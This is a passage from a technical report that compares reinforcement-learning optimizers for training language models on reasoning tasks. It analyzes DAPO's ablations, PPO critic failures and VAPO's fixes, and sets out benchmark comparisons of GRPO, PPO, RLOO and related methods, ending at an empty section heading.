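Averaging the loss over all tokens is one of five changes that DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) makes to GRPO. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, introduced the method in *DAPO*. In their experiments, plain GRPO brought the Qwen2.5-32B base model to only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model with its R1 method. The team then added the changes one at a time and reached 50%.

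The 3-point lead over DeepSeek is weak evidence about optimizers, because the two groups used different data and code. The increase from 30% to 50% is more informative, because the paper reports a score after each change.

The training set, DAPO-Math-17k, has about 17,000 competition problems, all with integer answers. If the original answer was an expression, a language model rewrote the problem to ask for an integer. For example, if the answer was $11-2\sqrt{6}$, the new problem gives the form $k-m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k+m+n$, which is 19. A program can check integers reliably, so fewer rewards are wrong. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. Using −1 instead of 0 doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the difference.

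In each round of training, the policy generates 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts. These 8,192 rollouts are split into 16 batches of 512, with one update per batch. Clipping can have an effect because each round has several updates.

DAPO also drops GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. The paper gives no separate score for this change.

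### Clip-higher

The *entropy* of a policy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. In the team's early runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly, and the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical. This *entropy collapse* is a particular problem for GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group.

Yu and colleagues blame the upper clipping limit. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has grown by 20% since sampling. A token that started at 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, but one that started at 0.9 never does, because its probability would have to rise to 1.08. The limit therefore holds back unlikely tokens, including those that might start a new line of reasoning, while letting the policy keep raising the probability of likely ones.

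*Clip-higher* raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The unlikely token can now rise from 1% to 1.28% in one round, and the difference compounds. If each round took the token exactly to the limit, getting from 1% to 50% would take 22 rounds under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The team kept the lower limit because loosening it would let updates push the probabilities of unlikely tokens toward zero, which would reduce variety again.

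The team found that tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. This fits the explanation, though part of it is arithmetic, because a token with a probability above 0.83 can't grow by a factor of 1.2 without exceeding 1. The entropy curves are better evidence, since they show that entropy stayed higher after the change. The model's samples also became more diverse. The paper doesn't compare 0.28 with other values, but the ScaleRL project later studied this question.

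### Token-level loss

Yu and colleagues give long responses more weight than GRPO's per-response average does. The policy can then learn more from long, good solutions and is pushed harder away from long, bad ones, which are often full of gibberish or repeated words. In their runs, entropy and response length both grew to unhealthy levels under GRPO's averaging.

Clip-higher therefore keeps entropy from collapsing, while token-level loss keeps it from growing out of control. The team found that a slow upward trend in entropy went along with better performance. If both changes help keep entropy in a good range, the benefit of each depends on whether the other is already in place.

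### Overlong answers

During training, the trainer cuts off any rollout that reaches the maximum response length. The truncated rollout has no final answer, so it counts as wrong even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Yu and colleagues regarded this as noise in the reward and tried two remedies.

*Overlong filtering* removes the cut-off rollouts from the loss, so the policy learns nothing from them in either direction. *Soft overlong punishment* keeps them and adds a penalty that grows with length. For a response of $|y|$ tokens and a hard limit of 20,480, the penalty is

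$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |y|\le 16{,}384,\\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384<|y|\le 20{,}480.\end{cases}$$

The penalty starts before the length limit. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone and earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A rollout that reaches the limit without an answer earns −1 − 1 = −2, less than an ordinary wrong answer.

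The two remedies affect length differently. The blogger kalomaze objects in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that filtering doesn't train the policy to finish within the limit, because answers that exceed it have no effect on the loss. Hard problems tend to need longer answers, so filtering also removes more of the training signal from them than from easy ones.

The baseline is also a problem, kalomaze argues, because the trainer computes advantages over the whole group before it removes the long rollouts. Suppose a group of eight has two correct answers, three wrong ones and three that were cut off. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58, so the total is zero. Removing the three cut-off rollouts raises the total to +1.73, so the net push on the remaining answers is upward. These are sound points about the mechanism, but the post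 offers no controlled experiment. It relies on Open-R1, an attempt to reproduce R1 in which training rewards rose while test scores fell, and kalomaze concedes that too many other factors could explain that result.

### Dynamic sampling

As the policy improves, all-correct groups become more common, and these contribute nothing to the update. With 16 rollouts per prompt, a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time yields an all-correct group 19% of the time. This rises to 44% at a success rate of 95%, and to 85% at 99%. Without a countermeasure, fewer of the 512 prompts in a batch contribute to the update as training proceeds, and the gradient becomes smaller and noisier.

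With *dynamic sampling*, the trainer replaces groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and updates the policy only once it has 512 groups that each contain both correct and wrong answers.

The method requires extra rollouts. The example settings in verl, the public training library the team built its code on, draw 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512. Yu and colleagues report that total training time hardly changed. In their system, each batch has to wait for its longest responses, so extra short ones add little time, and training also needed fewer steps.

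Dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful prompts per update constant, so the effective batch size doesn't shrink. The paper has no run with a larger unfiltered batch, so its results don't separate the benefit of selecting prompts from the benefit of having more of them.

### Where the 20 points came from

The table gives the paper's scores on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The last column shows which part of training each change affects.

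| Recipe | Score (%) | Gain | Part of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 | reward |
| + clip-higher | 38 | +2 | optimizer |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 | reward |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 | optimizer |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 | choice of prompts |

Handling overlong answers accounts for 9 of the 20 points that DAPO gains over GRPO, and dynamic sampling accounts for 8. Clipping and loss aggregation, the only two changes to how rewards become weight updates, account for the other 3 points, or 15% of the gain.

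Classifying these changes takes some judgment. Soft overlong punishment changes the reward. Overlong filtering is less clear-cut because it leaves the reward unchanged and removes rollouts from the loss. This report groups it with the reward because it excludes unfinished answers instead of treating them as wrong. Counting it as part of the optimizer would put the optimizer's share at 9 points. Dynamic sampling is part of DAPO, but a trainer could just as easily combine it with PPO or RLOO.

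### How reliable the breakdown is

The smallest gains could be due to chance. A score averaged over 32 attempts has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of at most 2.3. The gains from clip-higher (2 points) and token-level loss (1 point) are both below 2.3. Yu and colleagues still favor token-level loss because it made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier, which a final score would not capture.

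Variation between training runs adds more uncertainty, because the paper doesn't report repeating any step with another random seed. Repeats would be valuable, since the paper warns that small variations in data or settings can grow into large differences in outcome during reinforcement learning. The likely obstacle is compute, as one run takes 128 GPUs.

The gains also depend on the order in which the changes were added. Overlong filtering came first, when the recipe had the most problems left to fix, and dynamic sampling came last, when the policy was strongest and all-correct groups were presumably most common.

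Dynamic sampling may have gained specifically from being added after soft overlong punishment, which can give unequal rewards to a group of 16 correct answers. Suppose 15 of them earn 1 and one slightly long answer earns 0.9. GRPO divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, so the long answer gets an advantage of −3.87. A penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would give the same advantage. The update would then push the policy strongly away from a correct answer because it was slightly too long. Dynamic sampling discards this group, since all its answers are correct. Some of the 8 points may therefore come from removing a side effect of an earlier addition. Yu and colleagues don't report how often such groups occurred.

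The steps may not be cumulative. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), which members of the DAPO team wrote, most experiments in the paper, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it overlapped with the soft punishment. If the team dropped filtering when it introduced the punishment, the step from 38% to 41% measures the effect of replacing one with the other, and the 6 points credited to filtering come from a component that the final recipe doesn't contain.

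The same documentation reports the closest thing to a replication of the paper's results. The paper's 50% came from an internal version of the code, according to the public repository, ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua AIR's *DAPO* (2025). Team members later ran three versions of the recipe in the public library. The model scored 44% without token-level loss and dynamic sampling (41% in the paper), 50% with token-level loss added (42% in the paper), and 52% with the full recipe (50% in the paper).

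The last two changes together add about as much in the reruns (8 points) as in the paper (9 points). In the paper, token-level loss adds 1 point and dynamic sampling adds 8, whereas in the reruns they add 6 and 2. Using the rerun figures would raise the optimizer's share of the overall gain from 3 points to 8.

The 6-point estimate for token-level loss is weak because the 44% run used different GPUs and older software than the other two. The 2-point estimate for dynamic sampling is better controlled, since verl lists the same hardware, software and code version for both runs. Dynamic sampling was the last addition, so the paper's final step is also a leave-one-out test, and the reruns measured the same effect. The gain was 8 points in the paper and 2 points in the reruns. This gap suggests that none of the smaller steps in the table is very reliable on its own.

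A separate experiment in the paper is more consistent with the smaller figure. With dynamic sampling added to a baseline setting, the model reached the same performance in fewer steps. If the main benefit is speed, the gap in final scores depends on when training stops.

These doubts affect the individual numbers more than the broad result. The full recipe scored 50% in one codebase and 52% in another, and noise can't plausibly explain a 20-point gain over plain GRPO. The optimizer's share of that gain is far less certain. The paper's figure is three points, and the reruns would support a higher one.

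### A small test on Countdown

In an independent study, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) used each method to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the Countdown number puzzle. Lian then tested the trained models on four general benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, BBH (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options). The version of DAPO in the table had no dynamic sampling. Scores are percentages.

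| Model | GSM8K | MATH | BBH | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4 | 23.3 | 35.3 | 25.8 | 33.2 |
| PPO | 50.3 | 25.1 | 36.8 | 27.1 | 34.8 |
| GRPO | 50.8 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| DAPO, no dynamic sampling | 53.3 | 25.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 | 36.4 |

DAPO has the highest average, but it leads GRPO by only 1.3 points, and the two tie on BBH. The optimizers are within 0.7 points of each other on MATH and 0.1 on BBH. Lian reports no repeated seeds, so the ranking is tentative. The scores also measure how well training on one puzzle carries over to other tasks, not how well each optimizer learns the puzzle.

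Details of the evaluation can matter more than such differences. When Lian tested another small model, MobileLLM-R1-950M, raising the limit on answer length from 2,500 to 16,000 tokens increased its score on 500 MATH problems from 52.2% to 73.4%. The comparison of optimizers limited every model's answers to 2,048 tokens, which is fair as long as no model needs longer answers than the others. That may not be true, because DAPO's token-level loss consistently produced longer responses than GRPO.

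Lian also varied the group size and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. GRPO worked better with groups of four than with groups of two, but groups of eight were only slightly better than groups of four. DAPO also improved with larger groups, and did poorly with groups of two when it had no penalty. GRPO was most accurate with penalty coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01, and clearly worse with 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Using 0.04 for GRPO would have made DAPO look better than it should in a comparison.

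Lian also tested an entropy bonus, an extra term in PPO's loss that directly rewards variety. The policy explored more with the bonus, but its accuracy was consistently lower. This bears on the argument for clip-higher, because preventing entropy collapse is evidently not enough to improve results, at least on a task this simple and in a run of 520 steps.

Lian tested dynamic sampling with groups of eight. It improved the objective that the optimizer maximizes but not accuracy on the task. Accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. Each training step also took over 25% longer.

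DAPO's dynamic sampling keeps or discards whole groups of responses, and every group it keeps contains both correct and wrong answers. It therefore can't remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones, the best of which would then receive a positive advantage, as Lian suggests. Either Lian's code followed a different rule and the experiment tested another method, or it followed DAPO's rule and the result needs another explanation.

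The task may be part of that explanation. All Countdown puzzles are alike, so the policy may learn as much from a few mixed groups as from a full batch. Dynamic sampling is more useful on varied competition problems, where the policy can learn something different from each problem that replaces a discarded group. The early peak in accuracy also suggests that the small model soon learned most of what it could from the puzzle. If so, extra training signal could improve it only a little, whereas the 32B model in the DAPO experiments started near 0% on AIME and kept improving over a long run.

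The extra time that dynamic sampling takes may not carry over to larger systems either. Yu and colleagues found that the additional rollouts added little time because the longest responses held up the batch anyway. Short puzzle answers leave less idle time to fill. But Lian found that the overhead increased with response length. Long answers alone therefore don't keep the overhead low, and it probably depends on how much spare capacity the hardware has.

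## PPO with a critic against critic-free methods

In Lian's puzzle experiments, PPO, GRPO and DAPO scored within two points of each other. The gap was far larger on long reasoning tasks, because early attempts at PPO failed outright. In principle, a critic should help most on long answers, because its predicted reward can drop at the step where a proof goes wrong. PPO can then penalize that step more than the rest, but only if the critic's predictions are accurate.

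### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced PPO's failure to the critic. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They trained Qwen2.5-32B on contest mathematics, using PPO settings standard for training on human preferences. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the answers became much shorter. The checker gave no extra reward for short answers, so the shortening had to come from the advantages.

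One problem was the critic's initialization. Developers often start it as a copy of a reward model, since both networks turn a text into a number. But a reward model is trained to score only finished answers, and it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As a critic, it therefore predicts more reward as an answer gets longer, whatever the answer contains. If the prediction rises from −0.50 to −0.49 across a token, that token gets a credit of +0.01 even if it doesn't improve the answer. Advantage estimation adds up these changes over all later tokens, so early tokens get more of this unearned credit than late ones. Yuan and colleagues found this decline from early to late tokens in the advantages they measured, and they argue that it makes the policy favor tokens near the start, and therefore short answers.

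The other problem was $\lambda$, which shrinks the final reward's direct effect on early tokens. At the usual $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward's weight halves every 14 tokens. Over 1,000 tokens it is

$$0.95^{1000} = e^{1000 \ln 0.95} \approx e^{-51.3} \approx 5\times 10^{-23},$$

which is small enough to vanish in rounding error. With $\lambda = 0.99$ the weight would be 0.00004, and with 0.999 it would be 0.37.

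The critic's training targets normally use the same $\lambda$ too. At 0.95, each target consists mostly of the critic's own predictions for later tokens, on average 20 tokens ahead. Information about the reward therefore reaches early tokens in stages, because predictions near the end have to improve before they can provide better targets for earlier ones. If the critic starts out inaccurate, its targets contain its own errors for much of training.

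### Repairing the critic

Yuan and colleagues proposed two repairs and called the result value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. One is *value pretraining*, in which the critic learns to predict the actual rewards of answers from a fixed policy before policy training starts. With this change, answer length no longer collapsed, which supports the explanation that the critic's starting point caused the collapse.

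*Decoupled advantage estimation* uses two values of $\lambda$. The critic's targets use 1, so the target at every token is the reward the answer eventually earned. The policy's advantages use a lower value, such as 0.95, to limit noise. With $\lambda$ below 1, the advantages still depend on the critic's predictions at later tokens, and errors in those predictions bias the policy's update. Decoupling helps by making those predictions more accurate. Yuan and colleagues argue that using two values adds no bias to the update, but their derivation removes only the prediction used as the baseline.

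In runs with an 8,000-token context, plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO led GRPO by 48.8% to 38.9%. But GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (49.4% to 48.8%), and the two were nearly tied on programming contests. On AIME pass@32, VC-PPO scored 73.3% and GRPO 70.0%, a difference of one problem, so the repaired critic mainly made correct answers more frequent on problems that GRPO could also sometimes solve.

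The score was sensitive to how long the critic was pretrained. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, models whose critics had 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%. The 9.5-point gap between the best and worst of these was almost as large as VC-PPO's lead over GRPO.

Yuan and colleagues describe both value pretraining and decoupled estimation as essential, but they report no run without value pretraining. The run labeled as lacking decoupled estimation scored 29.4%, and its AIME results are identical to those of a run with $\lambda$ set to 1 for both the critic and the policy. It therefore seems to measure the harm from noisier policy updates, without any reward decay. With the critic's $\lambda$ held at 1, the score was 34.3% when the policy's $\lambda$ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1.

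### VAPO

A month later, a ByteDance team that included the lead researchers from VC-PPO and DAPO combined the two lines of work in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They started from plain PPO and made seven changes. With the Qwen2.5-32B base model, the full recipe scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 5% for plain PPO and the 50% that DAPO had reached without a critic.

VAPO keeps value pretraining and decoupled estimation and adds a rule that adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each answer:

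$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

An answer of 400 tokens gets the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, one of 1,000 tokens 0.98, and one of 10,000 tokens 0.998. The average look-ahead is $1/(1-\lambda) = \alpha l$ tokens, which is always 5% of the answer. For long answers this is much further than a fixed 20 tokens, but at any length the final reward still reaches the first token with a weight of only about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths. Early tokens still depend on the critic's predictions, so the rule is useful only if the critic is good.

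VAPO takes clip-higher and token-level loss from DAPO. It also samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, where the plain PPO run sampled one answer to each of 8,192. Finally, it supplements the usual update with a small imitation loss that directly raises the probability of correct answers. The team then removed each change in turn and retrained.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 (%) | Drop | What the missing part affects |
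|---|---|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 | | |
| Without value pretraining | 11 | 49 | critic |
| Without decoupled estimation | 33 | 27 | critic |
| Without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 | 15 | how the policy uses the critic |
| Without clip-higher | 46 | 14 | clipping |
| Without token-level loss | 53 | 7 | loss aggregation |
| Without imitation loss | 54 | 6 | extra loss on correct answers |
| Without repeated sampling per prompt | 55 | 5 | batch composition |
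| Plain PPO | 5 | | |

The three largest drops all concern the critic. The seven drops add up to 123 points, but the full recipe gains only 55 over plain PPO, so they are not shares of the improvement. Without value pretraining, the run collapses as plain PPO does, and the other six changes help little. Removing clip-higher lowers the score by 14 points and removing token-level loss lowers it by 7, while adding them in DAPO's stepwise ablation raised it by only 2 and 1, which also suggests that the effect of each change depends on the rest of the recipe.

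The drops show how much damage a bad critic does, but not how much a good critic adds over methods like GRPO and DAPO, which have none. The relevant comparison for that is VAPO's 60% against DAPO's 50%. The gap probably isn't due to chance, since three repeats of VAPO all peaked between 60% and 61%. But the team took DAPO's score from the earlier paper instead of rerunning it, and the recipes differ in more than the critic. VAPO uses an imitation loss that DAPO lacks, and without it VAPO scores 54%, only 4 points ahead. On the other hand, VAPO reached its score without DAPO's dynamic sampling. *VAPO* doesn't include the run that would settle the question, which would replace the critic with a group baseline and keep VAPO's other parts.

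The paper also reports that VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60% as many update steps. Step counts leave out the compute needed to run and train VAPO's critic and to generate the extra rollouts that DAPO discards, so it is hard to tell which recipe used less compute overall.

### Plain PPO with λ = 1

Plain PPO can score well above 5%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained the same 32B base model using PPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and none of VAPO's fixes. Training was stable, and the model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, close to the 47% DeepSeek reported with GRPO. The recipe also improved models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The main difference from the failed runs is that both the critic and the policy used $\lambda = 1$.

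At that value, every token receives the full reward, and errors in the critic add noise to the update but no bias. The critic also learns from actual rewards rather than its own predictions. This greatly weakens both causes of collapse that Yuan and colleagues identified, so a critic can start with poor value estimates without pushing the policy toward short answers. Open-Reasoner-Zero initialized its critic from the base model, with a random output layer.

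A critic can still give different advantages to tokens in the same answer. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.25 at the start of an answer, 0.6 after a promising setup and 0.1 after an algebra error, and the final answer is wrong. The opening tokens get an advantage of −0.25, the error gets −0.6 and the tokens after it get −0.1. GRPO would give them all the same advantage. The credit is still imprecise, since correct steps just before the error also get about −0.6. A very low $\lambda$ would confine most of the penalty to the error, but would depend entirely on the critic's accuracy.

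Hu and colleagues made one policy update per batch of rollouts, so clipping had no effect. Their "vanilla PPO" is therefore REINFORCE with a learned baseline for each token. If the critic learned only how often the policy solves each problem, the advantages would be close to those of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

When Hu and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.95, the training reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. They used a single $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic, so lowering it also brought reward decay into the critic's targets. In VC-PPO, Yuan and colleagues kept the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 and varied only the policy's, and 1 was the worst of the four values they tested. Despite their apparent conflict, both results are consistent with training the critic on undecayed rewards.

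They leave open which value of $\lambda$ is best for the policy, and the best value may depend on batch size. Open-Reasoner-Zero averaged 8,192 rollouts into each policy update, whereas VAPO split the same number into 16 smaller batches. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise that $\lambda = 1$ brings, so there is less reason to lower $\lambda$ when the batch is large.

Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.1% shows that PPO can work on long reasoning without special fixes. It doesn't show whether PPO is better or worse than GRPO, because Open-Reasoner-Zero includes no matched GRPO run and used its own set of about 129,000 problems. The comparison with VAPO's baseline is more informative, because the same base model trained with what both teams call vanilla PPO scored 5% in VAPO's run and 48% in Open-Reasoner-Zero's.

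### Opposite rankings on puzzles

Direct comparisons on smaller models give conflicting results about which method is better. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver has to work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. They compared PPO with GRPO and with REINFORCE++, a critic-free method that normalizes advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group. PPO clearly had the highest accuracy and reward, and GRPO performed worst.

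PPO was also 138% slower than REINFORCE++. If that means time per step, REINFORCE++ could take 2.4 steps for each PPO step, and a plot against training time might look different. Xie and colleagues used REINFORCE++ for their main experiments. They present the comparison as smoothed curves without final scores or repeated runs, so the size of PPO's lead is uncertain.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, January 2026) compared PPO and GRPO by training Qwen2.5-3B on the Countdown number puzzle for 250 steps with each method. GRPO scored slightly higher, at 0.5747 against 0.5665 for PPO. The score weights accuracy at 90% and correct formatting at 10%, so if both models always used the right format, their accuracies were 52.7% for GRPO and 51.8% for PPO. If the test used 1,024 puzzles, the size of the validation set in the study's other Countdown runs, the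 standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. The 0.9-point gap is well within that error, so Kim and colleagues are right to treat the methods as comparable.

The conflict is thus between a clear lead for PPO and a tie, and several differences between the experiments could produce it.

The critic needs time to learn. Xie and colleagues ran their main training for 3,600 steps, more than 14 times as long as the Countdown test. A critic retains what it learned from earlier batches, while a group baseline is computed anew for each prompt. Longer training should therefore favor PPO, provided the critic's estimates stay accurate as the policy changes.

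How much a critic can usefully predict depends on the task. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, a false deduction often makes everything that follows wrong, so a critic can learn to lower its predicted reward after such a mistake. A critic has less to add in Countdown, because the model can try one combination of numbers after another, and a failed attempt does little harm if there is room for another.

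The reward may have hurt GRPO in the logic experiment. A wrong but readable answer earned −1.5, and an unreadable one −2. If a group contains seven wrong but readable answers and one unreadable answer, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation turns this gap of 0.5 into advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. Seven correct answers and one wrong one would get the same advantages, so GRPO reinforces the wrong answers as strongly as it would correct ones. REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so it doesn't inflate small gaps in this way. GRPO inflates them less often with Countdown's simpler reward.

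Tuning alone can decide which method ranks higher if a team tunes one carefully and leaves the other at its default settings. GRPO was sensitive to the penalty coefficient in Lian's runs, and VC-PPO was sensitive to the length of pretraining.

### Tasks with several turns

More recent comparisons, on models that act over several turns, have also produced mixed results, although the case for a critic looks stronger in this setting because the situation can change a lot between the first turn and the last.

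Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. They used the same prompt and reward for every optimizer. The reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the reference. The table shows average accuracy over seven question sets and, for the larger model, the average number of searches per question.

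| Optimizer | 7B accuracy (%) | 3B accuracy (%) | Searches, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 43.7 | 32.8 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 31.5 | 1.44 |
| PPO | 42.2 | 29.7 | 1.97 |

PPO came last on both models, but it trained stably, while GRPO runs often collapsed. The final scores don't show this difference, and an unstable run's score depends heavily on when training stops. At 7B, the PPO-trained model searched about twice for every question, including simple ones where the other models searched once.

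Xu and colleagues attribute the extra searches to a critic that fails to mark them as useless. But the reward didn't penalize searching, so a harmless second search left it unchanged. Extra searches also can't explain PPO's lower accuracy on the 3B model, where all three methods led to exactly one search per question. The researchers attribute REINFORCE's stability to the absence of a baseline, which is surprising because baselines are normally used to reduce noise. A simpler possibility is that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, wrong answers produce no update, so training never pushes the policy away from any output.

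Social dialogue gave the opposite result. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to pursue a private goal in conversation, such as getting a friend to play a board game faster, without harming the relationship. With Qwen2.5-7B and the same reward design, the model trained with PPO achieved its goal 9.9 percentage points more often than the one trained with a multi-turn version of GRPO. The conversation partner was GPT-5.5. A language model judged success, and its scores agreed closely with human ratings in a check of 100 dialogues.

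Predicting values was much easier for this critic than for one used on long mathematical answers, because it made one prediction per turn instead of one per token, and a reward model scored every turn. At $\lambda = 0.95$ over 20 turns, the final reward still reaches the first turn with a weight of 0.36, so there is little of the decay that made PPO fail on long reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also explain why a group baseline should do badly here. By the sixth turn, one conversation may be close to agreement and another close to a quarrel, but GRPO compares both with the same average. They show that this increases the variance of the update by an amount that grows with the squared gap between each situation's true value and the average. The derivation assumes that PPO's critic predicts the true values exactly. Real critics make errors, so PPO has lower variance only when its critic's predictions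 are closer to the true values than the group average is. This is likely in social dialogue, because every turn receives feedback, but less certain in the search experiments, where the only reward comes at the end.

GRPO's instability in the search experiments may also depend on the base model. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared critic-free methods on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. One of the methods, LOOP, combines RLOO's baseline with PPO's clipping. With Qwen3 models, GRPO and LOOP lost entropy early and did worse than the other methods. With Qwen2.5-32B, RLOO collapsed rapidly, but GRPO and LOOP did not.

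## Many optimizers in one codebase

Most comparisons so far test one method against one or two others, often with different code or tuning for each. Two studies each compared more optimizers using the same training code, starting model and problems. Neither team had invented any of the methods it tested, so neither had an obvious favorite.

### Six optimizers on Qwen2.5-7B

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) mainly studied whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model lacks. To check that their answer didn't depend on the optimizer, they re-implemented six optimizers in the verl library and trained Qwen2.5-7B with each.

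The training set was 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The test sets were 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and MATH500, which comes from a different source. Every run used 128 prompts per batch, eight rollouts per prompt, a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer and no penalty for diverging from the reference model.

Of the six optimizers, only ReMax is new here. Its baseline is the reward of one extra response, which the policy generates greedily by always choosing the most likely next token. If rewards are 0 or 1, so is the baseline. If the greedy answer is wrong, ReMax becomes REINFORCE without a baseline, and wrong rollouts produce no update. If the greedy answer is right, correct rollouts produce no update and each wrong one gets an advantage of −1.

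The table gives pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, in percent. The last two rows come from a longer GRPO run. Its scores after 150 steps equal those in the GRPO row, so the comparison presumably shows all six optimizers after about 150 steps.

| Optimizer | Training problems | Held-out Omni-MATH | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 | 10.2 | 34.5 |
| RLOO | 28.6 | 28.1 | 75.0 |
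| REINFORCE++ | 28.2 | 28.0 | 75.4 |
| PPO | 27.2 | 26.8 | 75.2 |
| DAPO | 31.4 | 26.5 | 75.6 |
| GRPO | 26.1 | 25.1 | 74.4 |
| ReMax | 24.4 | 23.8 | 73.5 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 33.6 | 27.1 | 75.4 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 42.5 | 28.3 | 76.3 |

Every optimizer more than doubled accuracy on both tests. The best and worst differ by 4.3 points on held-out Omni-MATH and by 2.1 points on MATH500. ReMax is last in every column, and Yue and colleagues suspect that its binary baseline makes the updates unstable. The other five differ by at most 3.0 points on Omni-MATH and 1.2 points on MATH500.

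Yue and colleagues summarize the comparison with a *sampling efficiency gap*, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1, where smaller is better. The base model solves 69.1% of the held-out problems at least once in 256 attempts, which they treat as an upper bound on what training could make reliable. Calculated from their table of scores, the gap ranges from 41.0 for RLOO (69.1 − 28.1) to 45.3 for ReMax. They instead report a range from 42.6 for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO, but 42.6 is the value for DAPO.

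The correction widens the range from 1.3 points to 4.3. Since the gap subtracts each pass@1 from the same constant, it ranks the optimizers exactly as pass@1 does. It does show the size of the shortfall, which is more than 40 points for all six optimizers on the held-out problems. On the training problems the gap is smaller, at 35.8 points for DAPO.

### What DAPO's extra samples bought

DAPO leads clearly on the training problems, but its dynamic sampling needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the other methods. If all the extra samples replaced discarded groups, only between a sixth and a third of the groups contained both correct and wrong answers. At that rate, GRPO would learn from about 20 to 40 of its 128 prompts per step.

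The longer GRPO run allows a comparison with DAPO at a similar number of rollouts. GRPO generates about 460,000 rollouts over 450 steps, which matches the lowest estimate of what DAPO needs for 150 steps. At that point GRPO leads DAPO by 11.1 points on the training problems, 1.8 on held-out Omni-MATH and 0.7 on MATH500. GRPO also makes three times as many updates, so the total compute isn't equal, but sampling usually takes up much of the time.

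DAPO's result looks much like that of a longer GRPO run. Linear interpolation between GRPO's scores at 150 and 300 steps suggests that it would match DAPO's 31.4% on the training problems after roughly 256 steps. Its held-out accuracy would then be 26.5%, the same as DAPO's, and its MATH500 accuracy would be 75.1%, half a point lower than DAPO's. Each step with dynamic sampling therefore achieved about as much as 1.7 GRPO steps but required at least three times as many samples. The extra samples took little additional time in the DAPO team's own system, so the tradeoff could be better on other hardware.

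RLOO and REINFORCE++ don't fit this pattern. When GRPO reaches RLOO's accuracy on the training problems, its interpolated held-out accuracy is about 25.8%, 2.3 points below RLOO's. This is the best sign in the table of a real difference between optimizers, since both methods use about as much compute per step as GRPO, though each method was run only once.

Training longer had about as much effect as changing the optimizer. Tripling GRPO's training to 450 steps raised its held-out score from 25.1% to 28.3%, slightly above the score of every other method compared. Accuracy on the training problems rose by 16.4 points over the same period, so only about a fifth of the improvement carried over to new problems. The 450 steps amount to nearly 29 passes through the 2,000 training problems.

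### Fourteen configurations on a distilled model

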